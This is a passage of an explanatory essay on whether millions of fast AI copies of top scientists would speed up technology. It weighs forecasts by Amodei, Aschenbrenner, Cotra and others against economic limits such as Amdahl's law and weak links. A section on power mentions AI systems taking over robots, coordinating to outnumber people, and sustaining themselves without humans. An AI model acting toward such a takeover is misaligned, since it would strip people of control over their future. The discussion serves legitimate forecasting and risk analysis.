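# Would millions of AI copies of top scientists speed up technology? The "millions of von Neumanns" argument and its historical basis

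## The claim that AI will amount to millions of top scientists

The "millions of von Neumanns" argument is that technology will advance much faster once AI systems can do research as well as the best people. A human genius takes decades to grow up and can work on only one problem at a time. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run many copies, or instances, on the same kind of hardware, each working on a different problem. If one copy matched a great scientist, the company would have as many great scientists as its computers could run, all thinking faster than people. Several AI developers and researchers conclude that decades of science will then take a few years.

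The mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) came from Budapest and spent most of his career at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical form, wrote the founding book of game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, worked on the implosion design for the plutonium bomb, and in 1945 described the design most computers still follow. The Nobel laureate physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's suggested a species superior to humans. In the "millions of von Neumanns" argument, his name therefore stands for the highest level of human ability, and for ability that carries over from one field to another.

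The claim has three parts, which concern how good each copy is, how many copies there are and how fast they think. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same distinctions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Quality, number and speed help research in different ways. A better scientist may have an idea that nobody else would have had. More scientists can pursue more ideas at once, but adding biologists does not make a cell culture grow faster. Faster thinking shortens only the parts of a project spent thinking.

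### How good, how many and how fast

The fullest definition comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gave "powerful AI" six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, enough to prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, from text and video to internet access, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable people. It can order materials and direct experiments.
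3. It can take a task of hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, and the model works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for other software.
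6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei's summary is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, puts the present research workforce at roughly ten million people. One million copies at ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, would match that workforce in hours of thought, and all of that thought would be better than Nobel quality.

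In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of AI, and asked readers to imagine "say, 50 million people" of this kind appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that such systems could arrive within one to two years. The figure of 50 million is an illustration, and Amodei is also imprecise about speed. In a single sentence he describes AI systems as operating hundreds of times faster than humans and the imagined country as taking ten cognitive actions for each human one.

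In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the number of copies in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the tens of millions of AI chips that he expects companies to own by 2027. He assumes that the cost of producing a token (the word fragment that language models read and write) stays in the same range, and that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. On these assumptions, the chips could do the thinking of perhaps 100 million human researchers working day and night. That is about 14 trillion tokens a day, which fits his remark that the chips could generate an internet's worth of text daily.

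In this calculation, running more copies and running them faster use the same chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that a company could go from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times if it ran only one million copies, which would again match the output of 100 million researchers. To run 100 million copies at 100 times human speed, the copies would first have to find ways to run AI models with much less computing power. He expects this to happen soon, and each copy would then do a year's work in a few days.

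To illustrate the quality of these AI researchers, Aschenbrenner asks the reader to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Unlike human recruits, the copies would not need to be trained individually, because a company would train one and replicate it. Each copy could also learn from what all the others had tried, which no human recruit can do.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has an online supplement with a page titled *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The page describes a civilisation of copies of von Neumann, Marie Curie, Steve Jobs and some of the world's greatest workers and programmers, all running at 10,000 times human speed. At that speed, a year of thought takes 53 minutes. The page is mostly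 about waiting for experiments, because a bacterial culture that needs twelve hours to grow would take almost fourteen years from the copies' point of view.

### What the copies would achieve

Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI first exists. He bases this forecast on a small class of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Perhaps one of these is made each year, and Amodei thinks that together they drive more than half of all progress in biology. He believes that many more talented researchers could increase the rate at least tenfold. His reasons are that a few people make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many of the discoveries could have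 been made years earlier. Most also don't depend on one another, so a large population of AI copies could pursue hundreds of them at the same time.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one. The average pace is about the same in both cases, at least a hundred times today's, but the second leaves less time for experiments. Experiments take a minimum time, and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times because each round teaches them something they could not have deduced. The rounds are serial, so each must finish before the next can start. If a drug needs five rounds of animal tests at three months each, no number of copies can deliver it in less than fifteen months, but enough copies with enough laboratories could take a thousand drugs through those tests at the same time. The rate of discovery (the number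 of results a field produces per year) can therefore rise enormously while project time (the time one project takes from start to working result) hardly falls. Amodei's prediction is mainly about the rate of discovery.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, goes much further. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) quotes her description of a vast population of superhuman AI agents that takes over invention and builds its own successors. A year or two into that process, she expects "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology", the latter meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. She also told Rob Wiblin in an interview that there is a pretty good chance the world will have changed as much by 2050 as it has since people lived by hunting and gathering, which would fit 10,000 years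 of progress into 25.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes how this population would come about. AI research reaches "adequacy" when AI systems could make at least some progress without humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing all the people would, and "supremacy" when the work would go faster without people. Writing in 2026, Cotra thought adequacy was very close and parity perhaps a couple of years beyond it. At parity, she writes, it would be as if millions of researchers were advancing AI instead of thousands, and supremacy would follow within another year. Mining, chip-making and robot-building would come afterwards, once the improved systems had learned the physical skills, and the spacecraft would come last.

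MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The research effort available from AI grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies own roughly 2.5 times as much hardware for running models and get ten times as much out of each unit. Once AI effort equals human effort, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate. Their model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With both included, a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Even their conservative scenario supplies ten million times as much, which the model converts into a little over 300 years of progress. The prediction depends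 on the size of this increase, because almost 17,000 times the effort required for a century of progress produces only about three times as much progress.

That model treats research as thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the required effort is ten times larger. They find that the supply still exceeds it, and judge a century's worth of progress in a decade more likely than not. The factor of ten is a guess, and no amount of extra thinking can replace a test that takes two years. Their forecast depends more on another point, that progress is an average over fields. They accept that a century's worth of development could occur with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. This makes their forecast easier to fulfil than Amodei's, which requires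 a century's worth of cures.

The crudest form of the prediction divides the time that ordinary progress would take by the AI's speedup. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that another 500 years of ordinary progress would bring molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes, and concludes that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speedup could develop them in about five years. This is correct only if those 500 years would have consisted entirely of thinking.

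### Why speed bears on power

Much of the interest in these forecasts comes from people who worry about who will control such AI. If a country's AI systems made its technology advance ten times as fast, a one-year lead over its rivals would equal a ten-year lead at today's pace, and the rivals would face weapons they could not counter. For this reason, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. Amodei writes that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and that a dictator or company controlling one might do so instead. He thinks the best counterargument is that the geniuses have no bodies, but he answers that they could take over existing robots and speed up the design of new ones.

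In defeating a rival, the time it takes to finish a project matters more than the rate of discovery. A country can get rich from a high rate of discovery spread over a thousand fields, but to defeat an attentive rival it has to produce a particular weapon in quantity before the rival can copy it or strike first. If the factory takes four years to build however clever its designers are, the rival has four years to do either.

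Human decisions do not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century unfolding at ten times its real pace. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to settle on a reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Some versions of the worry about AI don't depend on such rapid progress. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumed AI systems of roughly human ability and argued that they could still come to outnumber people and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated.

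### Five limits and the ways round them

Amodei thinks a research project needs more than intelligence. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and he suggests asking in the same way how much a task gains from more or better thinking, and how soon. He calls these gains the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five things that limit them.

Physical processes limit how fast research can go. Cells divide and animals age at a fixed pace, hardware takes time to make, and experiments often have to be done one after another. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and greater intelligence would not obviously help. Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead. For three bodies moving under one another's gravity, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further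 ahead than present computers. People also impose constraints through laws, clinical trial rules and habits that change slowly, and Amodei blames regulation or misplaced fear for much of the limited use of nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, the laws of physics set a maximum speed for travel and a minimum energy for computation.

All but the last of these constraints may loosen with time. AI could develop a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals with experiments in a dish, speed up the building of a bigger accelerator, or improve the way regulators run trials. Amodei therefore expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, then less and less as it "increasingly routes around" them. This is plausible, but the dates are least certain here because every workaround has serial steps of its own. Someone has to build the accelerator, and showing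 that results in a dish predict what happens in patients requires tests in patients.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to get through slow tests more quickly. They accept that speeding up one part of a task doesn't speed up the rest. If a shopping trip takes two hours of riding and one hour in the store, replacing the horse with a car ten times faster still leaves the hour in the store. But they argue that a fast thinker can also reduce the time spent on tests. It can find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a faster one, run many unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It can also skip the test by building a device that works whichever theory is true, as they say engineers did with the clocks on GPS satellites.

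Their main example is general relativity. They say astronomers took eight years to test it on new data, at the solar eclipse of 1919, though the wait was under four years from Einstein's finished theory of November 1915. They argue that the wait delayed no real science because the theory already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The example does show how much a great mind can draw from little data, but it comes from a field where a few equations cover everything and nobody needed the eclipse result to build the next thing. A drug developer can't work out from a few equations whether a molecule harms the liver, and needs to know before going further.

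Aschenbrenner limits his argument to AI research, which people do entirely on computers, so it does not depend on biological experiments. He calls computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck. He claims only that a million times more research effort would make research ten times faster, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The AI copies would achieve this by running small experiments and extrapolating from them, choosing better experiments, and checking the code so thoroughly that each run worked the first time. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding silly bugs and low-value runs could alone save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. He also reports that a friend, James Bradbury, asked why, if more researchers would speed things up so much, the tens of thousands in universities do not contribute more to the progress of the leading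 companies.

### Institutions, and how hard the technologies are

The economist Tyler Cowen answered Amodei in two sentences on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen regards human imperfections and present institutional and legal constraints "as more binding than Dario does", so he expects slower progress, but he agrees with much of the rest. They disagree about the strength of one item on Amodei's own list of limiting factors, and neither gives a numerical estimate. Cowen's view is persuasive for medicine, since a cure reaches patients only after trials and official approval.

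Cotra expects the acceleration to begin in the AI industry, where the obstacles to adoption are weaker. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would probably delay adoption there by no more than a couple of years after the systems became capable enough. The industry is lightly regulated, already automates as much of its own research as it can, and can buy or build the suppliers that lag behind. She therefore thought it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could maintain and multiply themselves, including their chips and power stations, even if no humans were alive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, believes this might never happen. They argued over the shortcomings of humanoid robots and over tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of skilled workers.

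JS Denain and Anson Ho raise a different objection in a July 2026 essay, which appeared in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI but gives their own views. They split the argument into two claims. The first is that AI systems will improve very quickly once AI does all of AI research, which they find quite plausible. The second is that enough such systems would produce the science-fiction technologies within a couple of years, which treats a shortage of excellent workers as the main obstacle. Hardly anyone, they say, has examined this second claim. How long a technology takes to develop depends on the technology as well as on who develops it, and a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe. Yet forecasters who have thought hard about how good AI will be rarely ask how hard a particular technology is to develop.

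Denain and Ho propose that some people pick one technology, define it exactly, and state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. They would then estimate the time and resources needed. Similar exercises have worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Denain and Ho admit that they selected successful examples and that a full list of such attempts might look much worse.

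Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by arguing that nobody needs to. If a billion AI workers at the level of top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If the expert-level workers could not, people can debate which further abilities would make it possible. The only public attempt at this kind of analysis that they could think of was Damon Binder's work on energy. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in size within weeks.

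## How much time more and faster researchers can save

The kind of estimate Denain and Ho want has to separate how long a project takes from the rate of discovery. Suppose a field has 100 drug projects under way and each takes ten years, so it finishes about ten drugs a year. If AI copies start another 900 projects, the field will eventually finish 100 drugs a year, but the first of the extra drugs will arrive ten years after the copies begin. If the copies instead think fast enough to cut each project to four years, the field will finish 25 drugs a year with the same 100 projects under way. Faster thinking therefore shortens projects and raises the rate of discovery, while extra copies mainly raise the rate.

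The forecasts depend to different degrees on a higher rate of progress and on shorter projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade is an average over fields, so a higher rate might be enough. Amodei's forecast for medicine also relies mostly on the rate, but a cure that takes twelve years from first idea to approval would miss its ten-year window, however many other cures were in development. Cotra's spacecraft and a weapon that gives one country a decisive lead would both require much shorter projects. So would any forecast about technologies that build on one another. If engineers can't begin a machine until the previous one works, extra teams can't start early, and ten machines take ten times as long as one.

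### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much a computer gains when only part of its work speeds up. The same arithmetic applies to research. Let T be the length of a project and p the share of it that people spend thinking. They spend the remaining share, 1 − p, waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive, a building to go up or an official to sign. If thinking becomes s times faster, it takes pT/s instead of pT, but the waiting still takes (1 − p)T.

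new project time = T × (1 − p + p/s)

speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), which depends only on the waiting.

Suppose a ten-year project is 60% thinking and 40% waiting. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the six years of thinking shrink to 22 days and the project takes about 4.06 years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only those 22 days more, because the four years of waiting would remain.

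A project can therefore finish ten times faster only if waiting takes up at most a tenth of its original schedule, even with infinitely fast thought. At 100 times human speed, the limit is about 9%. At ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, the project can't include any waiting. The forecast that 500 years of progress will take five requires a hundredfold cut, so waiting could make up at most 1% of the original schedule, or about five weeks in a ten-year project.

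Thinking usually accounts for less of a project's length than it seems to, because people think while they wait. If a chemist plans the next experiment while the current one runs, planning faster doesn't shorten the project. Faster thinking saves time only when thinking is all that is delaying the project.

Copies can shorten the thinking time too, but only where they can divide the work. Suppose four of the six years of thinking go to separate problems, and in the other two years each step depends on the one before. Copies working at human speed could then cut the project to six years at best, however many there were. Cutting it further, toward four years, would require faster thinking.

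Institutions also cause many of the delays in research. The biologist Ran Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists ethics approvals for human and animal research, biosafety approvals, legal agreements between universities over data and materials, and permission to use protected genetic data, all of which take many months. Training a scientist takes years, visas take months, and revising a paper for a journal can take years. AI copies would remove some of these delays, since they need no visas and a company trains them only once. The approvals would still cause delays until institutions chose to handle them differently.

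### A million times as many researchers

Amdahl's law describes one project. For a whole field or economy, economists use an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = c × S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, c is a constant and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

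In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of research effort with the growth it produced. They found, for example, that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from that work. With these values, each time the level of technology doubles, the same percentage gain needs eight times as many researchers. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the forecasts of AI and growth that rely on equations of this type, including most of the well-known ones.

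Suppose the number of researchers rises a million-fold overnight and then stays there. If technology was growing at a rate g before the jump, the equation gives its level after t years as

A(t)/A(0) = [1 + (1 − φ) × g × 1,000,000^λ × t]^(1/(1 − φ))

The table uses a g of 1% a year, the figure Jones and Tonetti start from, and shows how many years the progress made in ten years would have taken at the old pace.

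| λ | Pace just after the jump | Ten years of progress if φ = 0 | Ten years of progress if φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 times the old pace | 1,151 years' worth | 420 years' worth |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | 462 | 190 |
| 0.25 | 32 times | 143 | 78 |
| 1/6 | 10 times | 69 | 46 |

Aschenbrenner's assumption that a million times the effort makes AI research ten times faster corresponds to the bottom row. Past growth doesn't show which row is right, because duplicated work and harder ideas both explain why so many more researchers have produced no faster growth, and the more one explains, the less the other does. A λ of 1/6 fits the same record with a φ of 0.5, and a decade then brings 81 years' worth of progress, so the lowest figure in the table is probably too low. The combinations that fit the record as well as Bloom and colleagues' values give about 80 to 420 years' worth of progress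 in a decade, so a century's worth is quite possible.

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that the equation holds for so many researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell points out that the equation assumes doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. This implies that with enough researchers, technology could advance at any speed. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make robots more cheaply at a factory. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

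Better tools could change this. If the engineers had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many improvements at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, a category that also includes software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, the research effort that counts is whichever is smaller: the effort available, or the effort that current tools allow people to use at the same time. If AI takes over research and its improvements produce more AI researchers, what happens depends on how fast these tools improve:

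- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast of ever faster growth stands.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell argues that even AI research has this problem, because there are too many possible experiments to run at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable numbers could only be 0 or 1, the model would have so many possible versions that a device storing them all would be too big for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Later steps in a training run also need the results of earlier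 ones, so extra chips allow more runs but don't shorten a run that already uses as many as it can.

Copies of an AI model would be easier to coordinate than people, which Trammell expects to bring a large, one-time gain. But identical copies share the same blind spots. He suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together might have developed quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins would have. Einstein never accepted that chance was fundamental in quantum theory, and Bohr spent years answering his objections. A hundred people with Einstein's convictions might have spent those years looking for a different theory. Trammell thinks developers will eventually be able to make a team of AI models more varied than any human team.

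Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a lack of parallelization technology did, and he still expects automated research to produce an explosion. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Until someone runs this test, his objection is a reason to distrust the top rows of the table, but there are no figures to replace them.

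### More thinking with the same equipment

Amdahl's law treats waiting as something that no amount of thought can replace. Often thought can replace part of it, as when a careful researcher gets an answer from three experiments where a careless one needs ten. Economists describe such partial replacement with a formula called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For research, L is the amount of thinking, K is the equipment for experiments and Y is the pace of progress. Thinking and equipment each have a weight of one half. Both inputs start at 1, so Y starts at 1 too. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are interchangeable when ρ is 1, and each is essential when ρ is below zero.

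If ρ is negative and thinking becomes infinite, L^ρ falls to zero, which leaves Y = (½)^(1/ρ) because K is still 1. Infinite thinking then makes progress 2 times as fast if ρ is −1, 32 times as fast if it is −0.2, and 1,024 times as fast if it is −0.1. At zero there is no ceiling. A ρ of −1 gives the same result as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half waiting, so CES with a ρ closer to zero is like the same law with a higher ceiling.

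The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. He applies these estimates to AI companies with unlimited AI researchers but no additional chips, which gives ceilings from just under 2 to about 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

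One of Davidson's reasons is that economists estimated ρ from situations in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by many factors of ten. They also studied the effect of adding workers to a factory, which is weak evidence about the effect of cleverer or faster ones. And AI researchers need chips only to run experiments, so a more efficient algorithm lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could increase their effective computing power for training at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

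A commenter on the post objected that the ceiling also depends on where the calculation starts. In the commenter's example, a world has all of today's AI chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee. If Bob set both inputs to 1 and used a ρ of −0.4, he would conclude that no number of superintelligences could do AI research more than about six times faster than he does alone. Real AI companies already far exceed that limit. The formula can therefore set the ceiling too low if thinking was unusually scarce at the start, and it is hard to know whether that is true of research today.

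### Weak links

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applies this kind of formula to Amodei's country of geniuses in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a large set of tasks, some for people and some for machines. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated, for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, how strongly research depends on its weakest inputs. The exponent was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. That study compared people with different track records working together, so it is only indirect evidence about people working with AI.

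About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Benjamin Jones calculates that research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely good at everything they do now. This combines two effects that multiply: removing the machines' share of the work would make research 1.5 times as fast, and laboratories could hire 1.5 times as much human labour with the money they no longer spend on machines. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, and microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings were needed for the rest, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

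The limit on research speed rises quickly as AI takes over more tasks from people. If infinitely capable AI did a quarter of the tasks that people now do, research could go at most 4 times as fast. The limit is 9 times at half the tasks and 225 times at 90%. So if people still had to do more than half of their present research tasks, even Amodei's geniuses could not speed up research tenfold. The same model allows enormous gains in mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thought. In drug development, AI can excel at one step and leave most of the others unchanged. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but a drug needs many more steps after that, and much of that work is done in the laboratory, as Benjamin Jones told an audience at the San Francisco Fed (*AI in Research & Development*, 2026).

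These figures measure progress for a given budget, so they describe the rate of discovery. The money AI frees can pay for more experiments at the same time, but it can't make any one of them finish sooner. His ceilings therefore overstate how much AI can shorten a project wherever the remaining tasks must be done one after another.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford University, applied the idea to the whole economy. They call essential tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output. Charles Jones's favourite example, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but somebody still has to decide which one. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post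 on the blog Conversable Economist, suggests that few people in 1970 would have predicted that the American economy would just keep growing at 2% a year, had they known how cheap computing would become.

Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are even harder to substitute for one another than Benjamin Jones does, with a ρ of about −2.3. They calculate that an infinite supply of software, which accounts for about 2% of the economy, would raise output by at most 2%. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share made up of thinking jobs, would raise output by 18%. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, output would rise only about 3.6-fold.

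Their long-run forecasts vary widely, and Charles Jones says growth could explode, "but slowly". If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would otherwise have been. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth accelerates sharply, reaching 13% a year by 2040 in the version Jones presented in May 2026. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person.

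The model measures national income, which is a poor guide to how long one technology takes to develop. Its 2% figure for infinite software assumes that nothing else in the economy changes, and it leaves out anything people might discover with the software. Dominic Coey (2026) makes a related objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the model, new ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern, while in practice companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. Coey also suggests that AI could change the exponents in the idea equation by helping researchers combine earlier work and choose what to try. Coey admits that such changes are much easier to suggest than to build into a model.

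A post on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that weak links will stop mattering in the way Jones and Tonetti assume once those links no longer depend on human labour. Its author expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

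Most of this disagreement is about when machines will take over the last essential tasks, particularly physical ones. The ceilings apply as long as people do a large share of those tasks. Amodei defines powerful AI as having no body of its own, so in its first years a country of geniuses would probably face those ceilings outside mathematics and software.

### Where scarce genius does most good

*Genius on Demand* (2025), by the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, studies where a manager should send geniuses while they are scarce. It begins with a story about von Neumann, who was asked a puzzle. Two cyclists start twenty miles apart and ride towards each other at ten miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between their front wheels at fifteen miles an hour, and the puzzle is to find how far the fly travels before they meet. The easy solution is that the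 cyclists ride for an hour, so the fly travels fifteen miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, and when the questioner supposed that he knew the trick, he said that he had summed the infinite series of the fly's trips.

Agrawal and colleagues define a genius as someone who can work out an answer afresh, as von Neumann did, while a routine worker extends what is already known. They place questions on a line, with one known answer in the middle. At a distance d from it, a routine worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q, which falls to zero at distance q. A genius's answer is worth 1 − ηd², where η (eta) measures how quickly new knowledge becomes harder to create. If q is 0.3 and η is 2, a genius adds 0.31 to what a routine worker would achieve at a distance of 0.1. The gain rises to 0.82 at 0.3, where the routine worker's answer becomes worthless. It falls to 0.5 at the ends of the line, a distance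 of 0.5, because the work is so much harder there.

Scarce genius is thus worth most on questions just beyond what ordinary experts can answer. The best questions for it move closer to existing knowledge only if new knowledge becomes difficult very quickly. Agrawal and colleagues find that AI geniuses should take over most questions once they are plentiful, and that the few human geniuses should move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, provided they are still better at those than the AI. If the AI geniuses are nearly as good as the human ones, routine workers have nothing left to do.

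In this model, a genius gets every answer by thinking, harder problems take more thought, and the genius never has to wait for an experiment. The model can't predict how long a project will take, but it does explain why one person can transform a project whose experts have reached their limits, yet add little to one that already has its answers and needs a factory.

### How far cleverness can shorten the waiting

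All these ceilings treat the waiting time, the equipment or the tasks that AI can't do as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that clever people can reduce the waiting. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they compare software with space probes. Programmers can test a change in minutes, so they try things that don't quite work and fix them afterwards. A probe gets one launch, so engineers work for years to get it right, fit as many experiments on it as they can, and include instruments that they can reprogram from Earth for new ideas. People already think more when experiments are expensive, and AI whose thinking costs very little could do much more of it.

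They also suggest ways to get more from each wait. An AI that wants to test many drugs could order a single bacterium that produces all of them, instead of asking a laboratory to make them one at a time. Or it could design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, letting the AI change an experiment without waiting for a technician. Nobody has built a general-purpose version of either, and developing one would also involve waiting.

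The ten-year example shows how much such redesign would have to achieve. With thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 4.06 years, of which 4 are waiting. If better experiments halve the waiting, the project takes 2.06 years, and the total speedup rises from about 2.5 times to almost 5. For a tenfold speedup, the waiting has to fall from four years to about eleven months. This seems possible where the wait consists of many short trials that researchers can combine or skip. It is much harder where the wait is one long event, such as building a reactor or following patients for three years to see whether they relapse. A drug developer can sometimes measure an early warning sign in the blood instead of relapse, but researchers first have to follow patients to show that the sign predicts relapse.

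Amdahl's law is exact for any given plan, but a cleverer team may find a better plan with less waiting. The share of time that today's projects spend waiting is therefore only a starting point for a forecast. The best evidence on how much further that share can fall comes from projects that suddenly gained better people or better information.

### Questions for past projects

Three questions apply to every such project: what was scarce at the time (ideas, information, skilled people, materials or machines), what the new talent or knowledge changed, and what everyone still had to wait for. If a team receives a finished design and its schedule hardly changes, design was not the bottleneck. A stalled project that succeeds soon after somebody has a new idea was probably held up by the lack of that idea.

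In each case below, talent or knowledge changed sharply or was unusually plentiful, and the dates of the main steps are on record. The cases are the Soviet atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, penicillin, von Neumann's computer and its weather forecasts, and three recent advances in biology. Some support the argument about AI and others count against it. These cases are followed by events in which countries gained or lost many scientists at once. Those events allow a fairer test because economists could compare the fields that lost people with similar fields that did not.

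Hand-picked cases can't give an average speedup. Most of them are famous because they succeeded, and a project that failed for lack of a genius may have left no schedule to study. In wartime, governments also paid for several approaches at once and relaxed their usual rules, so the waits were probably shorter than normal. And no project has had a million first-rate minds working at 100 times human speed, so such a workforce might have avoided delays that nobody managed to avoid in 1943.

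## The Soviet atomic bomb, a project given the design by spies

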